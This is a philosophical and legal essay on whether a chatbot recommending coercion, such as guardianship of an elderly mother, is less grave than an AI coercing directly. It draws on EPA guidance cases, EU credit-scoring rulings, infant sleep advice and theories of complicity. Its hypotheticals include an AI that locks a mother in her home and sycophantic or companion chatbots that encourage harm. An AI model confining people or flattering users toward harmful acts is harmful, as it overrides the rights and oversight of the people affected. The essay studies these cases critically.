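US federal agencies usually have to publish a draft and invite comments before making a binding rule. They can issue guidance much more easily, because officially it only explains what a rule means or how the agency intends to act. In the D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), power companies and industry associations complained that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used guidance to change the rules on monitoring air pollution.

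Under the Clean Air Act, factories and power stations need operating permits from state or local authorities, and the EPA can block a permit by objecting within 45 days. As the court read it, a 1992 rule required states to add periodic monitoring to a permit when the existing emission standard had no regular testing. In 1998 two EPA officials issued 19 pages of guidance that went further, directing states to check whether existing tests were good enough and to demand more if they weren't. A state could in principle turn a yearly smokestack test into a monthly one, and the companies said a single test could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

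The EPA argued that the court had no power to review the guidance because it wasn't binding. In the last paragraph, the agency had described the document as intended solely as guidance. The judges were not persuaded, because the EPA had ended all its guidance with the same paragraph since 1991, and they wrote that the rest of the document "reads like a ukase", meaning a tsar's decree. Hobbes had described the same practice more than three centuries earlier, writing that a father or a general may sweeten commands by phrasing them as counsel.

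The court looked at how the agency used the document. It held that guidance is "for all practical purposes 'binding'" if the agency:

- acts as if a document from headquarters controls what its officials do in the field;
- treats the document in the same way as a formal rule;
- bases enforcement on the policies in it; or
- leads companies or state authorities to believe that it will declare permits invalid unless they comply.

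Almost every state had followed the EPA's guidance, with Florida and Texas as possible exceptions. Relying on it, some state officials were insisting on instruments that measured smoke continuously, though the standard required only that a trained observer look at the smoke. The EPA argued that it could change the guidance at any time, but the court replied that "all laws are subject to change". According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the court set the guidance aside because it had impermissibly broadened the 1992 rule.

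By this reasoning, a chatbot's answer can work as a rule even if it includes the line "this is not legal advice" and the company can retrain the model next month. But the test also depends on the power to withhold permission. The states followed the guidance because the EPA could block their permits, and the companies complied with the states because they couldn't operate without a permit. A chatbot has no such power, so a daughter can go on looking after her mother at home without its approval.

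A later case shows that an effect on people's prospects isn't enough. The D.C. Circuit (2017) turned away a challenge to a change in how the EPA handled particle pollution from certain projects. Both sides accepted that the change would make projects slightly less likely to face legal restrictions. For the larger of the two particle sizes at issue, the court found that the new provisions bound neither the agency nor anyone else, so it had no jurisdiction to decide whether they were lawful.

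Judges see only the disputes that reach them. To study guidance more broadly, the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and non-governmental organisations for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He found that companies had several practical reasons to follow guidance they were officially free to ignore. Some needed the agency's approval before they could do business. Others dealt with the same officials regularly and wanted to stay on good terms, or feared the cost of an enforcement action even if they might win. Many also employed compliance staff who were inclined by profession to follow the agency's suggestions. The strength of these pressures varied widely between industries.

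Parrillo also asked why officials so often refused to allow exceptions. Officials wanted to treat companies consistently, and they didn't have time to consider each request. He usually found no scheme to avoid the formal procedure. Interviews like these can't show how common each motive is, but they make it plausible that office routine can produce something very like a rule without anyone intending it. This finding supports Claim A, which also concerns rules that nobody enacted. However, most of the pressures on companies came from depending on an agency that could hurt them.

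### A credit score treated as a decision

European data protection law comes closer to the daughter's case because it protects a person whom others are discussing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on whether this covered SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders (case C-634/21).

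A lender refused a loan to an applicant identified in court papers as OQ. When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the credit score, the company gave the score and a rough outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, which is almost exactly the defence an adviser would give.

The Court rejected it and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone were treated as making a decision, OQ could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked,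 but not from the agency, which did.

In February 2025, the Court clarified what such an explanation must contain in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

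OQ's position resembles the mother's. Neither took part in the exchange that affected them, and both would find it hard to discover what the adviser had said or why. The two cases differ in how far the adviser's output determines the decision. In the invented example in the last section, 86 per cent of the families whom the chatbot encouraged still didn't petition, so these families can't be said to have drawn strongly on the advice, as lenders did on the score.

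The SCHUFA test also ignores scale. It depends on how heavily the person with the power to decide relies on the output in each case. A score that determined the outcome for 50 applicants would count as a decision about each of them, while advice that changed the choices of 4,000 families out of 100,000 would not. In guardianship cases, the judge has the power to decide. If a court evaluator ran each file through a model and the judge almost always followed the result, the Court's reasoning would fit well, even if the model handled only a few dozen cases a year.

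### Babies on their fronts

Both legal tests would miss the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, one of the most harmful pieces of advice of the twentieth century. Before about 1950, mothers commonly put babies to sleep on their backs. The paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the front in his popular book on baby care from the 1956 edition until 1985, according to *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, a paper that uses the episode as a warning about weak medical evidence. Doctors who favoured the front thought it would stop babies from choking on vomit, reduce crying and leave their heads less flattened. It was a reasonable guess, and many other advisers made it too.

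The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts was also wrong. *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* reports case-control studies from Europe and the United States, which compared babies who died suddenly with similar babies who didn't. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of sudden infant death were 2.3 to 13.1 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs.

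In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Ruth Gilbert and colleagues pooled studies in the order they were published to find out when doctors could have known that front sleeping was riskier. The evidence available by 1970 already put the odds of sudden infant death for front sleepers at 2.93 times those for back sleepers. The margin of error was wide, from 1.15 to 7.47, but even the low end meant higher odds for front sleepers. Campaigns against front sleeping began only around 1990. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

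Those figures are estimates of deaths from a delay across whole countries, so they don't show how many deaths resulted from Spock's book. They also depend on the assumption that parents would have changed their habits as readily in the 1970s as they did later. Even a much lower estimate would mean a very large number of deaths linked to advice that nobody had to follow.

Simple arithmetic shows how it could happen without anyone noticing. Let d be the risk of sudden death for a baby on its back, R the number of times greater the risk is on the front, and s the share of babies who sleep on their fronts. The average risk is then

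d × (1 + s × (R − 1))

If the advice triples a baby's risk of death (R = 3), raising the share of parents who follow it (s) from 10 to 50 per cent raises the average risk from 1.2d to 2d, where d is the risk without the advice, so two-thirds more babies die. If d were one in 1,000 (this figure and the two shares are invented), 997 of every 1,000 parents who followed the advice would have seen no harm from it. A parent was no more likely to detect the error from her own experience than a single user is to detect a chatbot's bias.

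Spock had no power over any of these parents, and his book begins by telling them to trust themselves. Nor did they depend on him as the power companies depended on the EPA. They read him because they trusted him, and they could act on his advice at once because parents already have the authority to decide how a baby sleeps. A father who asks a chatbot whether to read his teenager's messages or lock up her phone can also act on the answer at once, whereas the daughter has to persuade a judge before she can act on a recommendation of guardianship. Advice on parental control is therefore closer to Spock's than advice on guardianship is.

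The correction also came largely through advice. Ding, Peng and colleagues note in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (2024) that sleep-related infant deaths fell sharply in the late 1990s after recommendations to put babies to sleep on their backs. They also cite a finding that one-fifth of US mothers don't follow this advice in the first six months. So most families seem to comply, but a large minority don't, even though the evidence is strong and infants' lives are at stake.

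### What influence can do by itself

The three precedents meet different marks, and the chatbot's profile is closest to Spock's.

| Mark | Chatbot on guardianship | EPA guidance | SCHUFA score | Spock on infant sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to a class | In effect | Yes | One method for all, one score each | Yes |
| Predictable | In total, not for one user | Largely | Effect of a low score, yes; the score itself, hardly | Yes, in print |
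| Claims an obligation | No | Yes, despite the disclaimer | No | No |
| Penalty for ignoring it | No | A blocked permit | None for the lender | No |
| Hard to refuse | Not for the user | Yes | For the applicant | Not for the parent |

Influence alone can satisfy the first mark and a good part of the second. Spock's case shows that it can also change what a whole population does, with results as serious as those of most laws. If "the same kind of influence as a rule-maker" means an effect of that size and regularity, the fourth premise of Claim A is plausible, provided that enough people act on the advice. If it means the power to bind people, the premise is false for ordinary chatbot advice. An obligation has to be imposed by someone who has a recognised right to do so, or whom others treat as having that right. An adviser can penalise people or make refusal difficult only if it controls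 something they need, as with the EPA's veto, or if a third party with that control follows the advice almost automatically, as with SCHUFA's lenders. Having more users doesn't give an adviser any of these powers. Whether an adviser without such powers can still share the blame for what users do is a separate question.

Chatbot advice could gain the features of a rule it now lacks without any change in the model. If a court screened guardianship petitions with a chatbot, and lawyers learned which petitions tended to pass, they would have the same reason to write petitions that pass as Parrillo's companies had to follow guidance. If a county agency told its caseworkers to follow the model's recommendations unless a supervisor approved an exception, those recommendations would bind the caseworkers.

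The advice to put babies to sleep on their backs has already become a rule for child-care centres in many US states. Licensing rules require it, and a centre that doesn't comply can lose its licence. A parent who reads the same advice in a leaflet is free to ignore it.

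## Why is recommending coercion usually judged less grave than coercing?

According to Claim B, telling one daughter to petition is less grave than keeping her mother's door locked, but scale closes the gap. Anthropic's constitution similarly treats direct harm as generally worse than facilitated harm, which someone else does with the help or encouragement of the agent being judged. A case with only one chatbot, one daughter and one mother shows what the gap consists of.

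Most people would probably judge the two cases differently even if the mother ended up equally confined. Possible reasons are that the daughter chose freely, the chatbot had less control over what happened, confining the mother may not have been its aim, the daughter had information it lacked, and she had to ask a court. These factors usually occur together, so it is easy to attribute the difference in judgment to the wrong one.

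### A free choice in between

An intervening choice is a free decision by another person that comes between an adviser's words and the harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of its legal effect in *Causation in the Law* (1959), quoted in Bazargan-Forward's *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016). They held that the "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided the second is not acting in concert with the first and either intends the harm or recklessly risks it. If a man buys a hammer and breaks a window with it, we trace the damage back to him and no further.

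How grave it is to recommend coercion depends partly on whether the person advised makes an informed choice and acts independently of the adviser. If the chatbot told the daughter that no gentler arrangement existed, and she believed it, her choice wasn't informed. If it also drafted the petition with her, the two were arguably acting in concert.

The principle seems to match how people think about causes. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, uses experimental psychology to argue that it is empirically well founded. But a common intuition may still be unjustified. The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish shared this intuition but admitted that its origin was "a bit mysterious". Bazargan-Forward, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, calls it "an intuition in search of a foundation".

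In "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1966), Joel Feinberg argued that people can cause one another's voluntary acts, and that the more expectable an act is, the less it breaks the causal chain. That seems right about ordinary life. If you ask a stranger the way to the station and she tells you, your question caused her answer, though she was free to walk on.

Alan Gewirth used a moral version of the principle to defend absolute rights. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) describes his example, in which terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, and that he isn't responsible for the deaths that follow, because the terrorists' knowing and intentional act comes between his refusal and the explosion.

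Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests this principle by changing the case. If the terrorists had demanded only Abrams's hat and he had refused out of stubbornness, it is hard to believe that he would bear no responsibility for the city's destruction. If he had instead given in to the original demand and tortured his mother to death, his act would come between the terrorists' threat and her death, so the principle seems to clear the terrorists. Hart and Honoré's version avoids that result because it requires the intervention to be free, while Gewirth's requires only that the second person know the circumstances and intend the harm or be reckless about it. Green concludes that the principle fails in both cases. At the least, a second person's choice can't cancel the first person's responsibility merely because it comes later.

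Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, goes further by comparing two killings. In one, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots at him, with an 80 per cent chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer truthfully tells a vengeful man named Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Omar will choose to kill Mouzone, and Omar does. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for both killings, because each time he acted freely, intending and foreseeing that his action would bring about Mouzone's death.

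Omar is fully to blame as well. Blomberg rejects the "pie model", on which there is a fixed amount of blame, so more for one person means less for the other. If he is right, we can't infer that the chatbot is only slightly to blame just because the daughter is greatly to blame. But his argument relies on Stringer's malice. He accepts that someone who brings about another's wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence is less than fully to blame for it, and a chatbot's bad advice would usually be reckless or negligent.

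### Control, intention and local knowledge

There is a more ordinary reason to judge advice less harshly, which is that it is less likely to lead to harm. Bazargan-Forward points out that when harm needs a second person's act, the probabilities multiply. Suppose the chatbot's advice makes the daughter 4 percentage points more likely to petition, and the court grants three petitions in four (both figures are invented). The advice then raises the chance of guardianship by

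0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. An AI that locks the door makes the mother's confinement almost certain.

Probability can't be the whole explanation, because the person further from the harm sometimes creates the greater risk of it. In an example adapted from Bazargan-Forward, advice sent to a family has a 95 per cent chance of prompting a capable sister to file a petition, which would have a 95 per cent chance of success. It has a 5 per cent chance of prompting a hapless brother to file instead, with a 5 per cent chance of success. The adviser has created a risk of about 90 per cent that a petition will succeed. If the brother files, his act carries a risk of only 5 per cent, yet if the petition is unjust, many people would still think he acted worse than the adviser.

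Some philosophers focus on how robust the connection is, meaning whether the effect would still have followed if circumstances had been slightly different. A locked door stays shut whatever the daughter's mood, but advice to petition may have no effect if her brother objects or the lawyer's fee is too high. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that a person is responsible for a result only if their behaviour was its most robust cause, which will usually be the choice of whoever acted last. Blomberg replies that foresight matters more. Someone who kills with a contraption of pulleys and marbles that would fail if any part were out of place is still a murderer if he knows that every part is in place. Foresight gives little reason to blame the chatbot, though, because it can't foresee whether one particular daughter will go to court.

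Intention only weakly explains the difference, because an adviser may want to hurt the mother and a careless carer may lock her in by mistake. At most, advising and coercing tend to differ in intention, since people rarely coerce anyone without meaning to but often give advice without caring much whether the other person takes it. Even that tendency is doubtful with AI. If a chatbot has no intentions, then presumably the AI at the door has none either, and intention can't explain why one is worse.

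We might instead look at the company's conduct. Voinea, Register and colleagues, in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), discuss a man whose AI companion encouraged his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth. They argue that companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm of this sort, to users or to others, because they shape a chatbot's personality and can monitor and change it after release. On this view, a company can be responsible for a lack of care without having wanted anyone hurt. Their account treats companion chatbots as fictional characters, so it may not fully apply to a chatbot consulted for advice.

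The daughter's own knowledge is a better reason for leniency. She may know that her mother left the gas on in the fortnight after her sister's funeral and never at any other time. If she doesn't mention the funeral, the chatbot can't take it into account, but she still can. Let w be the probability that a recommendation to petition is unsound, g the probability that she acts on it if it is sound, and h the probability that she acts on it if it is unsound. The chance that a petition filed on this advice is unsound is

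(w × h) / (w × h + (1 − w) × g)

With invented values of 30 per cent for w, 60 per cent for g and 20 per cent for h, the result is 12.5 per cent. An AI that acted directly on the same judgement would be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

This protection depends on h being lower than g, which may not be the case. A daughter who is exhausted, or who stands to inherit the house, might welcome unsound advice more than sound advice. If g is 40 per cent and h is 60 per cent, about 39 per cent of her petitions are unsound, compared with 30 per cent if she obeyed every recommendation. Only 18 per cent of recommendations would lead to an unsound petition, compared with 30 per cent if she always obeyed, but that is because she would file fewer petitions.

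### Who has the right to decide

Standing, the authority that a court has and the daughter lacks, can make the same act right for one agent and wrong for another. Thomas Aquinas made a similar point about theft in the thirteenth century, in a part of the *Summa Theologiae* that the University of Notre Dame's *Restitution* gives in English. He wrote that a thief must return what he took, but that only a judge can impose a further penalty, which the thief doesn't owe until the judge convicts him. This seems to imply that a victim who takes the penalty himself wrongs the thief, even if he takes exactly the sum the judge would have set.

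By the same reasoning, an AI that locks the mother in wrongs her even if a court would have approved. The court's involvement matters because it can hear from the mother, demand evidence, limit its order to the decisions she can't make, and reverse itself later. The AI gives her none of these protections. If a chatbot instead tells her daughter to petition a court, the decision stays with the court.

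But the advantage here comes from what the chatbot recommends, not from the fact that it only recommends. "Lock the front door at night and hide the key" is also just advice, and the daughter who follows it bypasses the court. By contrast, a father who asks whether to lock his teenager's phone already has the authority to decide, so nobody else has to approve, though he can still use that authority badly and the chatbot can still give him bad advice.

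### Degrees of complicity

Most of the reasons drawn from the mother's case so far are for judging the adviser leniently. But theories of complicity, which explain how someone can share the blame for another person's wrong, narrow the difference in gravity between recommending coercion and coercing.

Aquinas thought that whoever causes an unjust taking must help make restitution. In *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken*, he lists nine ways to be involved in a taking, including command, counsel and flattery. The commander has the chief duty of restitution, ahead even of the thief, because the commander is the main cause of the taking. A counsellor has a duty only if the taking probably resulted from the counsel, since counsel often isn't what makes people act. For the daughter's chatbot, the question is whether she would have petitioned without its advice.

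The same rule applies to flatterers as to counsellors. Aquinas had in mind someone who praises a man for his courage in stealing. A sycophantic chatbot does something close to this when it tells a daughter she is brave for taking her mother to court.

He also distinguished between stopping someone from getting a benefit and taking away one they already have. If someone advises against a benefit out of hatred before it is awarded, they owe the person who loses it some compensation, but not its full value. Getting an award revoked for an unjust reason amounts to theft. So malicious advice to strip the mother of rights she now has would be worse than malicious advice against restoring rights she lost years ago.

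Modern philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice has to make any difference. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases accountability on intentional participation. On his view, a friend who helps the daughter plan an unjust petition can't excuse himself by saying that she would have filed it without him. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that nobody can take part in a wrong without contributing to it causally, and that accomplices are distinctive because they contribute through somebody else's act. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, adds that these contributions come in different types, so persuading someone to race a car may work differently from lending her one.

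The disagreement matters for chatbots because it is easier to show that a chatbot influenced someone than that it intended to take part in anything. If the daughter had already made up her mind, then on Kutz's view a human adviser who joined in would still be to blame, but a chatbot might not be. On Gardner's view, whether either is to blame depends on whether the advice contributed to what she did.

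Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer something closer to a scoring system. An accomplice's blame depends on four factors:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- how far the accomplice is responsible for their own contributing act;
- how much that act contributed, or might have contributed;
- how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

The responsibility factor falls to zero if the act was involuntary, or if the accomplice couldn't have known that the act might contribute to the wrong or that the wrong was a wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse but isn't necessary for blame, so an adviser who should have known that the petition was unjust is already to blame. In their 2017 précis of the book, Lepora and Goodin say that contributions also vary in how proximate and how reversible they are. Advice that leads to guardianship would be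 a hard contribution to reverse, since courts rarely restore lost rights.

Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong is generally less bad than committing it. But the adviser can still be more to blame than the person who acts. In one of their examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but under duress, so Sam bears more of the blame. In their view, each person's blame depends on the wrong itself, not on the other person's blame, so even if fear or grief excused the daughter, it wouldn't excuse the chatbot.

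### How criminal law grades the participants

Criminal law sometimes treats persuading someone to commit a crime as seriously as committing it. In Germany and under US federal law, both can carry the same maximum sentence.

| Role | German Criminal Code | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Commits the offence | Full range of penalties | Full range of penalties |
| Orders or persuades another, who commits it | Same range | Same range |
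| Only helps | Reduced range, with at most three-quarters of the maximum fixed term | Same range |
| Urges it, but nobody commits it | Reduced range, for serious crimes only | Usually up to half the maximum term, for violent felonies only |

Under an English act of 1861, which is similar to the American rule, anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures a serious offence is liable to the same punishment as the main offender. *The Contribution of Complicity* proposes a different causal test for each role. Conduct counts as procuring a crime only if the crime wouldn't have happened without it, whereas encouragement need only contribute significantly. Offenders who face the same maximum can still receive different sentences. US sentencing guidelines, for example, recommend longer sentences for organisers and shorter ones for minor participants.

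These rules show that lawmakers have sometimes thought urging a wrong as bad as doing it, in cases with one adviser and one victim. But the rules apply only when there is a crime, and a daughter who petitions in good faith doesn't commit one. German law also requires the instigator to have induced the crime intentionally. If a chatbot advised locking the mother in her bedroom, a daughter who did so might be guilty of false imprisonment, but an adviser who was only careless wouldn't count as an instigator.

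An adviser's legal liability also depends on whether they persuade by telling the truth or by lying. The published version of Blomberg's paper reports that the Stringer who tells Omar the truth would escape liability in the United States, Germany and Sweden. If he had lied and framed an innocent Mouzone, an American court could convict him of instigating murder. A German court could convict him as a perpetrator under a doctrine called "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator", and Swedish courts may also relabel an instigator as a perpetrator.

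Blomberg doubts that the line between truth and lies matters morally, since Stringer wants and expects the same killing whether he lies or tells the truth. He accepts that drawing the line may still be good policy. Judges can't directly observe what someone foresaw or wanted, and a lie, an order or a threat is evidence of both. The law may be lenient towards honest advisers only because it is harder to prove what they foresaw or wanted, so it is a poor guide to whether persuading is less grave in itself.

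### Does it matter who does the coercing?

Strict consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, give no weight to the difference between advising and doing in itself. If the chatbot's advice and the AI's lock were equally likely to get the mother confined in the same way, the two would be equally grave to them. Gardner describes a wider group, which he calls agent-neutralists, who may agree that coercion is wrong whatever its results. They deny only that I should care more about avoiding my own wrongs than about preventing yours.

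Both groups can accept the everyday judgement. Advice usually carries a smaller risk, since the daughter may filter out some mistakes and a court may catch others. Gardner, who sympathises with the agent-neutralists, adds that people are generally better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, so they often do more good by attending to their own. These reasons support judging advice less harshly only because they suggest it will do less harm, so they don't apply when it would do at least as much harm as coercion.

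Gardner still thinks that everyone needs the distinction between principals and accomplices. Only the person who made a promise can keep it, although other people can remind her or help her. Likewise, only the daughter can answer for petitioning, and the chatbot or its maker can answer only for having contributed. The distinction determines who has to justify what, but it doesn't imply that contributing is less serious.

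Defenders of constraints on what an agent may do to others think more is at stake. Suppose the AI at the door learns that the mother's son plans to move her by force to a locked care home on Sunday, and that locking her in for the weekend would stop him. An agent-neutralist who compared the two confinements would probably tell the AI to lock her in. A defender of constraints would say that the mother has a claim against the AI that it not imprison her, and that her son's plans don't cancel this claim. On this view, the AI should warn her or call the police instead.

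The consequentialist will object that a rule meant to protect people from confinement has left the mother more confined. Frances Kamm answers such objections by arguing that constraints reflect people's status. If anyone were permitted to imprison the mother whenever that reduced the total amount of imprisonment, she and everyone else would be people whom others may use in that way. People may be harmed more often in a world with constraints, but nobody there has the right to treat them as a means of preventing harm.

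This is a serious reply, but it explains only why imprisoning the mother is especially grave, not why urging someone else to imprison her falls outside the constraint. To show that, its defenders would need to add something like the principle of intervening choice, which still lacks an agreed foundation.

### Three versions of the daughter's case

Suppose first that the recommendation is sound. The mother can't understand the danger she is in, two live-in carers have failed, and the chatbot suggests petitioning for a limited order. Theories of complicity don't apply, because there is no wrong for the chatbot to share in. An AI that locked the door itself would still wrong her, because it has no right to make that decision. Recommending coercion is therefore much less grave than coercing in this case, and almost all of the difference comes from the AI's lack of standing to decide. The chatbot's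 lack of control over the outcome doesn't count in its favour, since it would have done better by her if its advice had been more likely to succeed.

In a reckless version of the case, the chatbot recommends a petition in response to the gas and the tablets, without checking whether a shut-off valve and a weekly pillbox would be enough. The daughter's choice reduces the chatbot's blame less than before, because nobody has told her about the alternatives. Its lack of harmful intent doesn't distinguish it from a reckless jailer, who doesn't mean any harm either. But other people still have two chances to stop the mistake, which counts in the chatbot's favour. The daughter may think of a pillbox herself, and a judge who applies the law properly should refuse an unnecessary order. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the chatbot is still to blame because it should have known better, but its wrong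 is contributing to an injustice rather than committing one.

Suppose the chatbot gives the same reckless advice to a daughter who will do whatever it tells her. Her local knowledge no longer stops any of the bad advice, so if 30 per cent of its recommendations to petition are unsound, 30 per cent of her petitions are too. Yet the intervening choice is still formally hers, because she is an adult of sound mind, nobody has threatened her, and she knows what a petition is. Someone who thinks the chatbot is now more responsible must have been relying all along on its degree of control and the daughter's local knowledge, since this daughter is as free to refuse as any other.

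I think something has changed. Bazargan-Forward's theory of authority, in which one person decides and another carries out the decision, fits this daughter well. Blomberg (2024) explains in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* that, on this theory, the person who decides can be accountable for the wrongful purpose of what the other does. A human adviser who knew that the daughter would obey should choose her words as carefully as if she were signing the petition herself, though a chatbot that couldn't know this would have a better excuse.

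Even then, a judge must approve the obedient daughter's petition before her mother loses any rights. If the AI instead advises her to lock the front door and hide the key, no judge is involved. The mother is as confined as she would be if the AI had locked the door itself, and the main remaining differences are that the daughter could have refused and that she shares the blame.

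## Does scale remove that moral difference?

A chatbot that gives bad advice to 100,000 daughters can easily do more harm than an AI that locks one mother in her house. In the last section's invented example, a recommendation raised the chance of guardianship by 3 percentage points. If guardianship would be unjustified for every mother concerned, 100,000 recommendations would add, on average, 3,000 unjustified guardianships.

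This doesn't support Claim B, because it compares many recommendations with a single act of coercion. Someone who steals a pound from each of a million people takes more than someone who robs a shop at gunpoint, but that doesn't make stealing a pound as bad as armed robbery. To see whether scale removes the difference between recommending and coercing, we have to give both AIs the same number of cases.

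### Equal numbers on both sides

Suppose one AI recommends a petition in 100,000 cases, which adds 3,000 guardianships, and another confines 100,000 mothers itself. In a single case the figures were 0.03 and 1. Scale has enlarged both wrongs without changing the ratio between them, and the absolute gap has grown from less than one person to 97,000.

Consequentialists see no independent moral difference for scale to remove. They discount each of the 100,000 recommendations for its lower chance of harm, just as they would a single recommendation.

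Scale can still change the discount if the cases affect one another. With the earlier invented figures, encouragement raises the number of petitions from 10,000 to 14,000. If the number of judges stays the same, a one-hour hearing shrinks to about 43 minutes, and hurried judges might grant 90 per cent of petitions rather than 75 per cent. Guardianships would then rise by 5,100, from 7,500 to 12,600, instead of by 3,000. That is about 5 extra guardianships for every 100 recommendations, up from 3. A consequentialist should count the extra harm, but the rate is still far below one for every recommendation.

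### What numbers do to each ground

People who think that advising and coercing differ in themselves have to look at their reasons one by one, because numbers affect them differently.

The argument from intervening choice holds up well at scale. A daughter is no less free because thousands of strangers, whom she will probably never hear of, have received the same advice. Joel Feinberg's point that an expectable act does less to break the causal chain doesn't change this. Large numbers make the total number of petitions more expectable, but her own chance of filing one is still 14 per cent, however many other people ask.

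Having more users doesn't give a chatbot more right to make their decisions either. A chatbot with a billion users has no more right to decide where somebody's mother lives than one with fifty.

The daughters' knowledge of their mothers prevents more mistakes as the number of recommendations grows. With the last section's first set of figures, 100,000 recommendations lead to 6,000 unsound petitions, while an AI that acted directly on the same judgements would wrongly confine 30,000 mothers. The daughters would also ignore 28,000 sound recommendations, which is a loss if those mothers were in danger. Their knowledge protects less if they start to rely on the chatbot's description of their mothers, but that could happen just as easily with a small number of users.

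Advising more people doesn't make a foreseen harm an intended one. A railway that runs enough trains can forecast some deaths on the line without wanting any. But a company with 100,000 users could find out what its encouragement does, so it can't excuse itself by saying it couldn't have known. If it doesn't check, or finds harm and carries on, it is at least careless and perhaps reckless.

Control changes most with scale. The chatbot still has little control over any one daughter, but its maker can forecast the total closely and raise or lower it by retraining the model.

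### The case for collapse

The argument that scale removes the moral difference is strongest when the company knows what its advice does. Suppose it has tested its advice and found that encouragement sends about 4,000 more families a year to court. The company could make the model cautious again in the next update, but it changes nothing because users prefer the encouraging version. To the company, the daughters' free choices now look like part of a process with a known output. A factory owner who switches to a dirtier fuel knows in much the same way that more people in the town will get asthma.

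The company can't defend itself by saying that each answer made only a small difference to each mother's chances. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, counts it as a mistake in moral mathematics to ignore tiny chances when they affect very many people or when people take them very many times. His example is a nuclear engineer who disregards any risk of one in a million. If a reactor has many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, and there are many reactors, a catastrophe will come fairly soon. A 3-point risk is much larger than that. If an adviser imposes it on 100 families independently, the chance that at least one mother loses her rights because of the advice is

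1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Advice has been less grave than coercion in large part because someone else would look at the case afresh. The company might answer that a court will do this before its advice affects the mother. But the doctor, the lawyer and the court's evaluator may all have consulted the same model, and the judge may have 43 minutes to hear the case. If one model becomes popular enough, the mother may not find anyone who will consider her case independently of it.

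I find this last point the most worrying part of the argument. It differs slightly from the rest because it depends on how many of the people around one mother use the model. Four such users could be enough to leave her without an independent judge, while 100,000 users who each deal with a different mother might not make any court less independent.

### The Harmless Torturers

Parfit uses a famous example to illustrate the idea that many small contributions can add up to a grave wrong. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers had his own victim and turned a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim could not feel the difference made by any single turn, but together the turns caused severe pain. Then the torturers reorganise so that each presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer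 makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts just as wrongly as before. The explanation he considers least controversial is that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

By this reasoning, a company can't clear its chatbot by showing that each answer had only a slight effect, because it is responsible for the combined effect of all the answers. The company is in a weaker position than a Harmless Torturer, who can say that he pressed his button only once. It is behind all 100,000 answers, so it is more like a torturer in the Bad Old Days.

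Parfit, who devised this argument, withdrew its appeal to what groups together do in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He had come to think that the effects of each single act were explanation enough, and that it couldn't matter morally whether a person added to harm from other people or from nature. Since all the chatbot's answers come from one company, the argument here doesn't depend on whether he was right.

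It does matter if several companies give the same bad advice. Suppose there are three, and any daughter who hears caution from one asks another. No company would then change anything by improving only its own model. According to the 1984 book, each may still be acting wrongly as one of a set. According to the draft, the companies act wrongly together, but no single company acts wrongly if we judge by the actual facts. The draft adds that if trying to improve matters can't make things worse, and there is any chance that enough others will try too, each company ought to try. If going first would do some harm, the problem is harder because each company needs to predict what the others will do.

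Parfit also argues against dividing responsibility among those who jointly cause an outcome. He considers a rescue that needs exactly four people to save a hundred trapped miners. If each rescuer counted as saving only twenty-five, a person who could save fifty others alone ought to leave, and the hundred would die. He concludes that each of the four counts as saving all hundred, with the others' help. By the same reasoning, the company is responsible for all 3,000 extra guardianships, not just a third of them, even though each also needed a daughter and a judge. It isn't responsible for the other 7,500, because they would have happened anyway.

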